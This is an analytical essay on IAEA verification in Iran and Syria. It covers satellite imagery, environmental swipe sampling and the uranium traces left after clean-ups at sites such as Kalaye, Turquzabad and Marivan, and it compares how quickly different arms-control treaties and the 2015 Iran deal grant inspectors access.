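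Images cannot show what the cylinder is for, whether it survived the bombs of March 2026, or whether Iran has since removed it under the tarpaulin. They also cannot detect uranium dust on a wall or PETN in a storeroom. More images would narrow the dates further but would not answer these questions, because in each case a roof blocks the view.

A tarpaulin over a building at Parchin is also weaker evidence of forbidden work in 2026 than it would have been before 2024. In 2012 nobody had bombed the site, so a covered building was more suspicious. After two strikes, an Iranian commander would want to hide repairs from another attack even at an ordinary munitions workshop.

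Images are more useful for checking whether something large has moved. Diplomats say Iran stored much of its enriched uranium underground at Isfahan, where it had filled three tunnel entrances with soil by early February 2026. Anyone removing the uranium through those entrances would have to dig them out first, and frequent images should show the digging. But a lack of digging would indicate that the uranium is still there only if it was inside when the entrances were filled and there is no other way out. Inspectors would have to go in to confirm that it was inside.

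### The state of access in November 2026

Iran has not let the IAEA into the bombed nuclear facilities since June 2025. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The same month, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance for the first time in 20 years. At a Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

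Grossi asked for less in his report of 13 November, encouraging Iran to consider "incremental steps" to let inspectors return. He acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. The IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% that a bomb requires, and the agency does not know what has happened to it.

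On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Najafi, again speaking for Iran, answered that blaming it for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV, Iranian state television, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran has a real security concern, much like Iraq's over the mapping of its presidential sites, because inspectors would learn what had survived the strikes. That is a reason to negotiate over how the agency handles such information, but it does not explain why nobody has checked the uranium for 17 months.

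An agreement to reopen the bombed plants to inspectors would not automatically include Parchin, where Iran has declared no nuclear material at Taleghan 2. To enter Taleghan 2, the agency would need either broader rights than a routine visit gives it or another special arrangement like the one in 2015.

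## What traces survive a clean-up at other sites?

At Parchin the laboratories found only two particles of processed uranium, which the IAEA considered too few to mean much. The laboratories found undeclared uranium at four other sites that Iran had cleared and at two sites in Syria. Whether a clean-up works depends on how much dust the original activity gave off, where the dust settled and which surfaces inspectors are allowed to wipe.

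### From a swipe to an isotope ratio

An inspector who suspects a clean-up uses a cotton cloth to wipe places that cleaners tend to miss, such as the top of an air duct, a crack in the floor or the underside of a bench. The cloth picks up ordinary dust along with any uranium, and may hold only one grain of uranium among millions of grains of dust.

At the laboratory, technicians shake the dust loose in a liquid or suck it off the cloth, spread it on a small flat disc, and then look for grains that contain uranium. In one method, they lay the dust against a sheet of plastic and put both in a research reactor, where neutrons split some of the atoms of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb requires. The fragments scar the plastic. After a chemical bath, the scars appear under a microscope as a small star beside each uranium grain, which a technician can pick out with a needle. A newer method, secondary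 ion mass spectrometry, needs no reactor. The instrument fires a beam of charged atoms at the disc to knock atoms off the surface, then sorts them by mass to map where the uranium lies.

The measurement also relies on sorting by mass. A magnetic field bends the path of heavy atoms less than that of light ones, so each isotope arrives at a slightly different place and the instrument can count them separately. A single grain contains enough atoms for this. A sphere of uranium dioxide one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms, of which about 92 million are uranium-235 if the uranium is natural. An instrument that counted only one atom in a hundred would still register about 920,000 uranium-235 atoms, with a random error of about 0.1%.

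The ratios reveal several things about where the uranium has been:

- Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. A higher share means that somebody has enriched it, and a lower share usually means that it is the waste left over from enrichment. From 20% upwards it counts as highly enriched.
- Uranium-236 hardly exists in nature. It forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron in a reactor without splitting, so a detectable amount means that at least some of the uranium has been in a reactor.
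- A grain with the natural ratio could have come from soil. Analysts then look at its shape and chemistry. Fluorine, for example, points to conversion, the process that turns uranium ore into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment machines use. The IAEA calls grains that people have processed "anthropogenic".

Analysing a whole cloth in bulk would average these grains together, so a few highly enriched grains among many natural ones might raise the average only slightly. Measuring the grains one at a time shows that two kinds of uranium are present.

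### How many grains survive scrubbing?

Solid uranium dioxide weighs about 11 grams per cubic centimetre. For a sphere one micrometre across:

Mass = density × volume ≈ 11 g/cm³ × (π ÷ 6) × (0.0001 cm)³ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹² g

A uranium dioxide sphere one micrometre across weighs about 6 picograms (trillionths of a gram), which is more than the smallest amount the International Atomic Energy Agency says it can detect. A milligram of uranium dioxide would make about 170 million of these spheres. If cleaners remove 99.99% of them, about 17,000 remain.

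The calculation assumes that all the grains are the same size, and the result depends heavily on that size. Spheres ten micrometres across weigh a thousand times as much, so a milligram contains only about 170,000 of them and the same cleaning leaves 17. The calculation also assumes that every grain is equally easy to remove, in which case a second, equally good cleaning would reduce the 17,000 to about two. In practice, the grains that survive the first cleaning are mostly in cracks or under paint, where another wash does little.

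Inspectors also have to wipe a place where some of the grains are. Suppose the 17,000 grains are spread evenly over 1,000 square metres of floor, wall and ceiling, and each swipe covers a tenth of a square metre and picks up a tenth of the grains there. A swipe then collects 0.17 grains on average. The chance of collecting at least one grain is 1 − e⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the average number collected, so it is 16% for one swipe and about 97% for twenty. But if workers have replaced every wall and floor that inspectors may touch, all 17,000 grains could be on a rubbish tip, and the chance would be close to zero however many swipes the inspectors took. Scrubbing therefore protects a state much less than removing the building or deciding where inspectors may go.

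### Cleaned but still standing: Kalaye and Turquzabad

In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran had made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. It denied that anyone had used nuclear material there. The IAEA asked to visit the workshop and take samples to check this (IAEA 2003). When inspectors went in March, officials kept them out of one building, saying it was used for storage and they had no keys.

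In July Iran again refused to allow sampling, according to the IAEA's August report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Inspectors took swipe samples during a visit from 9 to 12 August, about five months after they had found the door locked. By then the premises had changed considerably. Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory, and the agency warned that the changes might affect the accuracy of its sampling.

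The clean-up at Kalaye did not prevent the IAEA from finding uranium. The agency's November 2003 report says samples from the site contained grains of both low and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. The IAEA told Iran this on 16 September. In a letter of 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium hexafluoride, and it later said it had enriched uranium to 1.2%.

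The particles made Iran's denial much harder to maintain, but they were probably not the only reason for the admission. The IAEA's governing board had given Iran until the end of October to correct its failures, and the agency's centrifuge experts had already told Iran that it could not have built such machines without testing them with the gas.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes events at Turquzabad, an open-air warehouse for shipping containers in Tehran. In September 2018 the agency had information alleging that the site had stored nuclear material and equipment. Satellite images showed items leaving between mid-July and mid-August that year, and workers scraping and landscaping the ground from early November. The agency questioned Iran in January 2019, and Iran replied that there had been no undeclared material or activity. Inspectors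 took samples in February.

The laboratories found several processed grains of natural uranium whose composition suggested they came from uranium conversion. Further analysis found low-enriched grains containing uranium-236, and slightly depleted ones. The agency first told Iran about these later findings in September 2020, more than 18 months after the visit. Fully analysing the traces left by a clean-up may take much longer than the clean-up itself, which can be done in weeks.

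Iran's scraping at Turquzabad failed to remove the traces, but the containers were gone. The agency could therefore show that uranium or contaminated equipment had been there, but not where it was now. If Iran's aim was to keep the equipment, it lost little by leaving traces behind.

### Demolished sites

Demolition can be a thorough way to clean up a site, as Lavizan-Shian in Tehran shows. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes the site as a former headquarters of Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Iran razed it in late 2003 and early 2004. Albright's institute published satellite images of the cleared ground, and the IAEA used them to ask for a visit. It made the request on 22 June 2004 and its inspectors entered on 28 June, according to the Japanese nuclear material control centre JNMCC (2022).

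Six days was fast compared with Kalaye or Parchin, but the buildings had been razed months before the request. Iran also refused to show inspectors the rubble. The IAEA reported later in 2004 that it had tested soil and plants from the site and found no nuclear material, but it cautioned that any would be very hard to detect after the razing. Albright and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that sampling was impossible. In 2020 the agency decided another visit would have "no verification value".

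Demolition at Varamin was less effective. The IAEA assessed that between 1999 and 2003 Iran ran an undeclared pilot plant there that processed uranium ore into oxide and possibly, on a laboratory scale, into uranium hexafluoride. In 2004 Iran demolished most of the buildings, scraped and landscaped the ground, and removed containers. Inspectors still found processed uranium when they took samples in 2020. Iran said the plant had made sodium sulphate, which would not explain the uranium.

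The amount and form of the uranium may explain the difference. Four years of handling ore and powder at Varamin would spread far more dust than drilling a metal disc, which the IAEA believes happened at Lavizan-Shian. The clearance at Lavizan-Shian may also have been more thorough. But Varamin raises doubt about the 2020 decision not to return to Lavizan-Shian, because it is a comparable site where traces remained after bulldozing and 16 years.

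Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, had an area for outdoor explosive tests with two bunkers, and a separate group of support buildings. Iran began demolishing the support buildings in July 2019, immediately after the IAEA told it what the Turquzabad samples contained. According to the IAEA's chronology, the agency sent its first questions about Marivan in August and did not ask for access until January 2020. Albright and colleagues, however, describe the demolition as a reaction to a request for access.

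Iran therefore started before anyone had officially named the site. It may have guessed that Marivan would be next, because results from one site had shown what inspectors could find at another. Iran said that a ministry had sold the buildings to a private individual, who had knocked them down for the metal. That could be true, but the timing makes it hard to believe.

Iran first refused the visit, then agreed to it in August 2020. The samples again contained processed uranium. Inspectors could not enter the control bunker at the test area, and satellite images later showed that the bunkers were gone. Iran said that unknown people had looted them and that it had then demolished what was left. An inspection can also prompt a clean-up, so anything inspectors leave for a second visit may be gone when they return.

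Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007, and Syria cleared the wreckage and put up a new building on the spot. The United States did not tell the IAEA until April 2008 that the destroyed building had allegedly been a nuclear reactor not yet in operation. Inspectors visited that June, nine months after the bombing.

IAEA inspectors still found a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles at the Syrian site, the agency reported in November 2008. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles that hit the site. The IAEA thought this unlikely because they had the wrong shape and composition for uranium munitions, which are normally made from depleted uranium.

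In 2008 the IAEA asked to see three other places in Syria that it thought might be connected with Dair Alzour. Syria did not let inspectors sample them at the time, and satellite images taken soon after the request showed landscaping and the removal of large containers. The agency sampled all three places in 2024. In September 2025 it reported finding a significant number of processed natural uranium particles at one of them. Some of the particles were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide. The Syrian government, which replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024, said it had no information that could explain the particles.

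The table sets the sites side by side, in the order in which the agency first took samples.

| Site | Request or trigger | Clean-up | First samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye, Tehran | Request to check Iran's denial, early 2003 | Premises altered between March and August 2003 | August 2003 | Low and highly enriched uranium |
| Lavizan-Shian, Tehran | Published satellite images; request on 22 June 2004 | Razed in late 2003 and early 2004 | 2004, soil and plants | No nuclear material |
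| Dair Alzour, Syria | American information, April 2008 | Wreckage cleared and site rebuilt after the bombing of September 2007 | June 2008 | Processed natural uranium |
| Turquzabad, Tehran | Allegation of September 2018 | Items removed from July 2018; ground scraped from November | February 2019 | Processed natural, low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium |
| Varamin | Questions in August 2019 | Mostly demolished and scraped in 2004 | 2020 | Processed uranium |
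| Marivan, near Abadeh | Questions in August 2019 | Support buildings demolished from July 2019; bunkers after the visit | 2020 | Processed uranium |

### Whose uranium was it, and what was it for?

A uranium particle shows that nuclear material, or something contaminated with it, has been at a site, but usually not who brought it or why.

The highly enriched grains at Kalaye could have meant that Iran had secretly enriched uranium far beyond 1.2%. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. The agency had found highly enriched grains in a new enrichment plant at Natanz before Iran put any uranium into it, which gave this explanation some support. More than two years later, the IAEA (2006) was still tracing the source of the low-enriched grains and some of the highly enriched ones. The IAEA's 2021 report on Iran's safeguards agreement describes such particles as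 coming from imported centrifuge components, and says the enriched and depleted grains at Turquzabad resembled them.

So the samples correctly showed enriched uranium, but an analyst could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about who had enriched it. To trace a grain, analysts need something to compare it with, in this case the foreign parts or earlier samples from them. Comparison also has limits at Turquzabad, where Iran International reports that the agency found uranium enriched to as much as 19% and had "no assessment regarding the source".

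Iran said, in comments that the IAEA circulated in June 2025, that its security authorities had found further clues that sabotage had contaminated the other sites. An isotope ratio cannot rule this out, because a planted particle looks the same as any other. But a saboteur would have had to put suitable particles at three sites, and Iran gave the agency no evidence that anyone had. Sabotage would also not explain why the containers were removed. A laboratory mistake is less likely still, because the agency's laboratories and several others analysed the samples from Varamin and Marivan.

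The source of the uranium particles found at Marivan remained unconfirmed. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, Iran eventually attributed them to a mine and chemical laboratory that another country had once run there, and in May 2023 the IAEA called this explanation "possible" and said it had no more questions. The other country had earlier told the IAEA that it saw no link between its organisation's work and the particles. The IAEA has since made clear that calling a matter "no longer outstanding" does not mean it is resolved.

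The purpose of a site is even harder to determine from dust. The natural uranium at Dair Alzour was consistent with fuel for a reactor that had never run, but it would have looked much the same if the building had only stored uranium. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, relying mainly on images from before and after the bombing, the building's size and layout, and its supply of cooling water.

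Some of the suspected weapons work at Marivan, as at Parchin, may have left no uranium to find. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA assessed in 2025 that Iran carried out four explosive tests at Marivan in 2003, using full-scale hemispheres of the kind that would compress a bomb's core. Those tests may have used only explosives and inert metal. The IAEA also assessed that Iran was planning a "cold test" of a complete device, with natural or depleted uranium in place of the weapons-grade core, but it has no information on whether that test took place. Even where uranium particles are found, they cannot show what was on a drawing or what an official intended to build.

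The agency's formal conclusion of May 2025 was only loosely tied to where inspectors had found uranium particles. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) reports that the agency concluded Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and related activities at three places, Lavizan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The list includes Lavizan-Shian, where the samples had contained no uranium, but omits Marivan, where inspectors did find uranium.

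### What else outlived the cleaning

The case against Lavizan-Shian rests on other evidence, including photographs that the IAEA showed Iran in 2019. The agency concluded that in 2003 somebody there drilled at least one of ten discs of natural uranium metal and chemically processed the flakes at least twice. The ten discs weighed about 10 kilograms in all. In its 2025 report, the agency said the uranium was "used in the production of explosively-driven neutron sources", or neutron initiators. Inspectors looked for the drilled disc at a declared laboratory in Tehran that had made similar ones. They could not identify it, or rule out that Iran had melted it down and mixed it with declared metal.

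Several other kinds of evidence survived because they were outside the building that Iran cleaned:

- Iran had imported two small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride in 1991, and in March 2003 inspectors noticed that 1.9 kilograms of the gas was missing. Iran blamed leaking valves and summer heat of up to 55°C, but later admitted using it for the tests at Kalaye.
- Iranian officials said in early October 2003 that they had scrapped all the centrifuges from Kalaye. They had in fact stored them elsewhere in Tehran, and showed them to inspectors at the end of the month.
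- The man who had run the centrifuge research had no detailed technical reports to offer, but he did have his personal notebooks.
- Iran had denied ever making uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate step towards the gas. Waste from a different set of experiments turned out to contain some made from depleted uranium, and in August 2003 Iran admitted the work. The laboratory that had done it no longer existed.
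- Iran supplied a list of imported and home-made centrifuge parts in October 2003, and the agency obtained its own information about where the foreign ones had come from. Iran could burn its copies of the orders but not the suppliers' copies.

Earlier satellite images also provided evidence about whole sites. Iran told the agency that nothing had happened in the support area at Marivan between 1994 and 2018, but images from those years contradicted this. Iran also called the agency's photographs of the bunkers fabricated, although they matched both the satellite images and what inspectors had seen on their visit.

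Images also linked the sites. In the summer of 2018, lorries with similar features appeared at Marivan and Turquzabad in the same weeks that items were leaving Turquzabad. The IAEA had indications, supported by the particles, that the containers at Turquzabad had come from Varamin when Iran dismantled the plant there. Albright and colleagues describe how Iran had sorted the equipment by contamination and by whether it was worth keeping, and had marked five of the 13 containers as essential. Iran had moved the most useful part of the plant intact and stored it for years, until 2018. The IAEA does not know where it went next.

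## How quickly do inspection agreements give access, and is it quick enough?

The IAEA reached Turquzabad after the containers had gone, and it entered the building at Parchin after Iran had renovated it. Inspection agreements can require much faster access. Iraq had to admit inspectors as soon as they arrived, the Additional Protocol allows as little as two hours' notice, and the 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran up to 24 days to settle a dispute over entry. These periods start at different points, so a fair comparison has to count the full time it takes to get access.

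### The Additional Protocol: two hours or 24

Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another part of a nuclear site they are already checking, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* notes that the IAEA can give less than two hours' notice in exceptional circumstances. NNSA (2020), the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, lists checking that a closed plant really has closed as one reason for a visit.

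The protocol lets the agency specify any location, but outside the places a state has declared, access is for taking environmental samples. Inspectors have no general right to search an office for papers. A state that cannot let them in may offer a neighbouring location or another way to answer the agency's question.

The 24-hour notice period can also start late. If the IAEA has a question about a state's declaration, it must normally let the state answer before asking for access, unless it thinks the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. At Marivan, Iran had about five months' warning from the IAEA's questions before any notice period began.

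Most states have an Additional Protocol in force, but Iran applied its protocol only provisionally under the 2015 deal and stopped in February 2021. The European Union has since urged Iran to start applying it again, according to Agence Europe's *EU urges Tehran to resume its nuclear commitments*.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention: up to five days

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory, whether or not that member has declared the site. No member has ever demanded one. The timetable appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. With the shortest permitted notice, and a state that uses every hour it has, it runs as follows:

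- **Hour 0:** The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, tells the state which site it will visit.
- **Hour 12:** The inspectors arrive at an agreed point of entry to the country.
- **Hour 24:** The state must begin recording the vehicles that leave the site.
- **Hour 36:** The state must accept the boundary that the accusing member has drawn around the site, or propose another that includes all of it.
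- **Hour 48:** The state must have brought the inspectors to the boundary, where they start their own watch on the exits.
- **Hour 120:** The state must let the inspectors in.

The two sides may dispute the boundary for up to 72 hours after the team reaches it, which accounts for most of the last gap. Inspectors should get into most already declared plants within 39 hours.

The convention has no freeze, so work inside the site can continue. Inspectors at the boundary can photograph traffic, search departing vehicles within agreed limits, and take air, soil and wipe samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside it. But they may not search people who leave or their private cars. In the earlier notation, *F* is zero for anything that staff can burn, pour away or carry out in a briefcase, so the state has all 120 hours to get rid of it. The state has much less time to remove a tank that needs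 a lorry, because it must record any lorry leaving after hour 24, and inspectors can ask to search the lorry from hour 48 at the latest.

The convention lets a state remove sensitive papers from offices and log off computers to protect unrelated secrets. The state must then make every reasonable effort to show that what it withheld has no bearing on the accusation. However, inspectors cannot know what was on a desk before they came in, so the procedure suits a search for chemicals and production equipment much better than a search for orders or laboratory notes.

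### The test ban treaty: about six days

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Inspectors have therefore only practised its on-site inspections, as in a large exercise in Jordan in 2014.

Under the treaty, the accused state learns of a request within six hours. The treaty organisation's executive council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and at least 30 of its 51 members must approve the inspection. The team must reach the country within six days of the request, and then still has to travel to the area. A chemical challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

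A state can do little in six days about the main evidence of an underground test. The explosion leaves a cavity and shattered rock far below the surface, causes small aftershocks, and produces radioactive gases that seep up through cracks. These gases decay on their own, so delay harms this kind of inspection even if the accused state does nothing. Half of the xenon-133 decays in 5.2 days, and half of the argon-37 in 35 days. If the request came on the day of the explosion, about 45% of the xenon and 89% of the argon would remain on day six. By day 60, about 0.03% of the xenon and 30% of the argon would remain.

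### Iraq: immediate access

In August 1991 the Security Council demanded that Iraq give inspectors immediate access to any site they wished to see. Iraq still kept them waiting 50 minutes at one building and 23 days at another.

The Council repeated the demand in November 2002, and this time Iraq largely complied. Blix told the Council in January 2003 that Iraq had let his inspectors into every site they wanted to see, promptly with one exception. The deadline was the same as in the 1990s, but American forces were now assembling in the Gulf. This suggests that Iraq responded more to the penalty it expected than to the wording of the rule, though by 2003 it also had much less to hide. The Council ended these inspection powers in 2007.

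### The Iran deal's 24 days, step by step

The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), had a special procedure for places Iran had not declared:

- **Before day 0:** The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned about a place and asks for an explanation. The text sets no time limit for this exchange.
- **Day 0:** If the explanation does not satisfy the IAEA, it asks for access and gives its reasons in writing.
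- **Days 0 to 14:** The two sides try to agree. Iran may propose some other way of settling the question.
- **Days 14 to 21:** If they fail, the dispute goes to the Joint Commission, in which Iran, the six powers and the European Union have one vote each. The commission advises on the "necessary means" of resolving it, by consensus or by at least five votes out of eight.
- **Days 21 to 24:** Iran carries out those means.

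The commission's rules, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), required it to meet within three days of a request in such cases. That could leave its members only four days to decide. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union had five votes in total, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China if they voted together.

Even a favourable vote did not guarantee entry on day 24. *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors’ Access to Suspicious Sites*, from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, points out that the commission could choose a remedy other than a visit. If Iran ignored the decision, a separate dispute process could take another 30 days before the matter went to the Security Council. The centre therefore put the real delay at 54 days.

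Even the 54-day count leaves out the opening exchange, because the agreement's 14 days start with the request for access. Senator Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, made this complaint in The New York Times' *Provision in Iran Accord Is Challenged by Some Nuclear Experts* (2015), saying Iran would already learn from the first questions what inspectors were looking for.

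The 24-day limit was a compromise. Albright (2015), in his Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, said that as far as his institute could tell, Iran had wanted three months and the other side at most a few days. Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary, who had helped negotiate the deal, told senators that the 24-hour rule still applied. He described the 24 days as an addition to that rule, setting a time limit on disputes that had previously had none.

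Twenty-four days was a great improvement on the nearly 44 months that Iran kept the IAEA out of the Parchin building. But a state that needed time to clean up would have good reason to start a dispute. Albright wanted the six powers to respond as soon as a delay passed 24 hours, for example by slowing their approval of exports to Iran.

The Iran nuclear deal took effect on 18 October 2015. The United States withdrew on 8 May 2018 and took no further part in the deal's meetings, according to the EEAS's *Nuclear Agreement*. Britain, France and Germany brought back the earlier United Nations sanctions in September 2025. Iran, Russia and China rejected that step and said the deal expired the following month, on the ten-year end date described in SIPRI's yearbook. Either way, the 24-day procedure no longer operates, and no dispute is known to have gone all the way through it.

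### Would uranium traces have been enough?

In written testimony in July 2015, Moniz (2015) argued that 24 days was short enough because environmental sampling finds microscopic traces even after a clean-up. His example was Kalaye, where inspectors found uranium despite a delay of about six months. Politico's *Moniz* (2015) reports that his department had also tried in experiments to clean up very small amounts of uranium, and failed. How far that result applies to Iran depends on whether the testers only scrubbed surfaces or also tore out walls and ducts.

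Heinonen drew the opposite lesson from Kalaye. He told The New York Times that the renovated parts of the workshop showed no trace of enrichment, and that the uranium turned up in parts Iran had not renovated. According to Albright, inspectors found it in a ventilation duct that Iran had forgotten to replace. If so, they found the uranium because Iran made a mistake, which it would know to avoid next time. Heinonen expected Iran to have clean-up plans ready to carry out at once if it cheated on the deal.

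The disagreement was narrower than it looked. Albright thought Iran could probably move or disguise three things within 24 days:

- tests of high explosives for a nuclear weapon
- a small factory making centrifuges
- a small enrichment plant of tens or at most a few hundred advanced centrifuges, if Iran had designed it for quick removal and to contain any leaks

He thought Iran would struggle to hide large-scale uranium conversion, a plant with thousands of centrifuges, a reactor, a reprocessing plant (which separates plutonium from used fuel), or explosive tests with natural uranium. Moniz's department agreed about the explosive tests. One of its officials conceded to the newspaper that Iran might at first conceal work on explosive triggers, but said that later tests would leave "uranium spread all over the place".

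They differed more over small amounts of uranium. Heinonen's main worry was the manufacture of uranium metal parts for a bomb. Kelley (2016), in *Cutting Through the Fog on ‘Possible Military Dimensions’ to Iran’s Nuclear Programme*, answered that nobody could clean up such a workshop in 24 days. Each stage of the work leaves waste:

1. Workers heat uranium tetrafluoride with magnesium in a strong steel vessel to make metal. This contaminates the vessel and leaves a residue of magnesium fluoride containing uranium.
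2. They melt and cast the metal under vacuum. Thin films of uranium on the furnace walls burn and flake off as fine dust, and the pump oil becomes contaminated too.
3. They machine the casting to shape. A fifth or more of the metal may come off as chips, many of which burn in air.
4. They recover the valuable scrap with acids, which creates more liquid waste.

Staff also need showers and a laundry, and the wastewater carries uranium into sewers or septic tanks. A state would practise all this many times with natural or depleted uranium before using scarce bomb-grade uranium, and each trial would spread more uranium. Iraq's casting building at Al-Atheer covered about 5,000 square metres.

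Kelley's argument is strong for a production line but weaker for a small experiment. The IAEA concluded that somebody had drilled a uranium disc at Lavizan-Shian, yet its samples from the site contained no nuclear material. Lewis notes that vacuum equipment once stored there did carry enriched uranium, though Iran blamed the foreign supplier. Sampling sewers and septic tanks also helps only if inspectors can reach them.

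Iran took months to raze Lavizan-Shian, so 24 days might be too short to raze a site, but a more recent case suggests that Iran can work faster. Landay (2025) reported in August 2025, about two months after the war began, that Iran was quickly demolishing buildings at a nuclear-related site in northern Tehran that Israel had bombed. Albright's institute thought the purpose was probably to remove evidence of weapons work, though clearing bombed buildings is also ordinary. The case is only a rough guide to how fast Iran could raze an intact site, because the bombing had already done part of the demolition.

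Moniz and his critics were also measuring success differently. Moniz told Politico that Iran could not be confident of having cleaned everything up, which is an argument about deterrence. Heinonen was talking about the chance of detection. Suppose a 24-day clean-up had a 70% chance of removing every trace. The 30% risk of exposure might well deter Iran, depending on the penalty, but if Iran took the risk anyway, inspectors would probably miss the violation.

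Supporters of the deal also pointed to its other controls. In August 2015, 77 non-proliferation specialists called the deal "effectively verifiable" because it covered the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops, according to Physics Today's *Experts say Iran nuclear agreement is sufficiently verifiable*. A secret enrichment plant would need uranium, and inspectors would notice if any went missing. Heinonen (2015) agreed in testimony to the House of Representatives that the IAEA would detect any substantial diversion of declared material in time.

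That is a good answer for work that uses uranium from known sources. It does not cover uranium smuggled in from abroad, as the Bipartisan Policy Center objected, or weapon design, which needs little or no uranium. Robert Einhorn, a former American negotiator with Iran, told The New York Times that the more significant a secret activity was, the harder it would probably be to remove the evidence in 24 days. His rule works for enrichment, where the important plants are large, but works badly for weapon design, where a few explosive tests and a set of computer files could matter a great deal.

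The traces that survived at Varamin support Moniz's view on uranium handled in quantity. Heinonen and Albright were right about explosive tests without uranium and about small workshops that never handled it. Their argument is even stronger for papers and movable equipment, which Iraq had removed in far less than 24 days. It is unclear who is right about small amounts of well-contained uranium. The evidence from Kalaye and Parchin can't resolve this, because Iran had months to clean Kalaye and years to clean Parchin.

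### Two closed sites in 2020

In late January 2020 the IAEA asked to take samples at Varamin and Marivan under the Additional Protocol, so Iran should have admitted inspectors after 24 hours. Iran refused, saying it had no duty to answer allegations about past activities and considered such questions closed since 2015. But the IAEA's board had closed only the file on possible weapons work. The new inquiry was about whether Iran had declared all its nuclear material, as the Arms Control Association explains, and Iran's safeguards agreement still required it to do so.

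The protocol sets no penalty for missing the 24-hour deadline. The agency could only report the refusal to its board, which waited until 19 June to pass a resolution calling on Iran to cooperate. Russia and China voted against it. Iran held out for another two months, until Grossi went to Tehran. On 26 August, about seven months after the agency requested access, he and Iran agreed dates for both visits.

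The Iran deal's 24-day procedure was still available in theory. But after the United States left the deal, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union had only four of the five votes they needed in the Joint Commission. The fifth would have had to come from Russia, China or Iran itself.

The Europeans could have started the process for restoring United Nations sanctions, but that would probably have ended the deal they were trying to save. The Bipartisan Policy Center had warned in 2015 that the only recourse against a refusal was to restore all the sanctions, and that inspectors would hesitate to start such a high-stakes confrontation over a site they merely suspected. Smaller penalties, such as the export delays Albright proposed, would have been easier to use.

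The IAEA still found uranium at both sites despite the delay, according to diplomats who spoke to Reuters, as reported in Israel Hayom's *IAEA says it found uranium traces at 2 sites Iran barred it* (2021). Iran had already demolished buildings at both, so much of the visible evidence had gone before the IAEA asked for access. Nobody outside Iran knows whether anything else left either site during those seven months.

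### The case for slower access

Short notice also has drawbacks for a state that is keeping its promises. Inspectors in a military laboratory may see the design of a conventional missile, and an engineer in a chemical plant can learn much about a rival's process from the layout of the pipes. The United States, which pressed hard for access to Iran, protects itself against this. *22 USC 8122* (published by OpenJurist), the American law on Additional Protocol visits, makes access subject to the terms of any warrant and to the government's right to limit what inspectors see.

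Protecting such secrets takes some time, but probably not weeks. For most declared plants, the chemical convention limits the briefing and discussion before entry to three hours, which is long enough for staff to cover a machine or lock away a file. Large or unfamiliar sites may need a few days, but even that doesn't come close to justifying 24 days.

A second objection is that governments could use inspections as fishing expeditions, asking to see one sensitive site after another. The Iran deal addressed this by requiring requests to be made in good faith, kept to a minimum and justified in writing. But written reasons show the accused state what to remove. The Bipartisan Policy Center also feared that intelligence services would stop passing information to the IAEA if Iran was going to see it. The OPCW's arrangement has smaller drawbacks, because its council can use its 12 hours to stop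 an abusive request while the inspectors are already travelling.

A longer wait does little to answer Iraq's complaint about espionage, because a bunker's position and the thickness of its walls don't change in 24 days. Rules about who can join the inspection team help more. The chemical convention excludes nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from the team, though the accuser may ask to send an observer. The Iran deal generally admitted inspectors only from countries that had diplomatic relations with Iran, which excluded Americans. This probably wasted American expertise, as Corker complained, but it left Iran little basis for calling the inspections an American spying mission.

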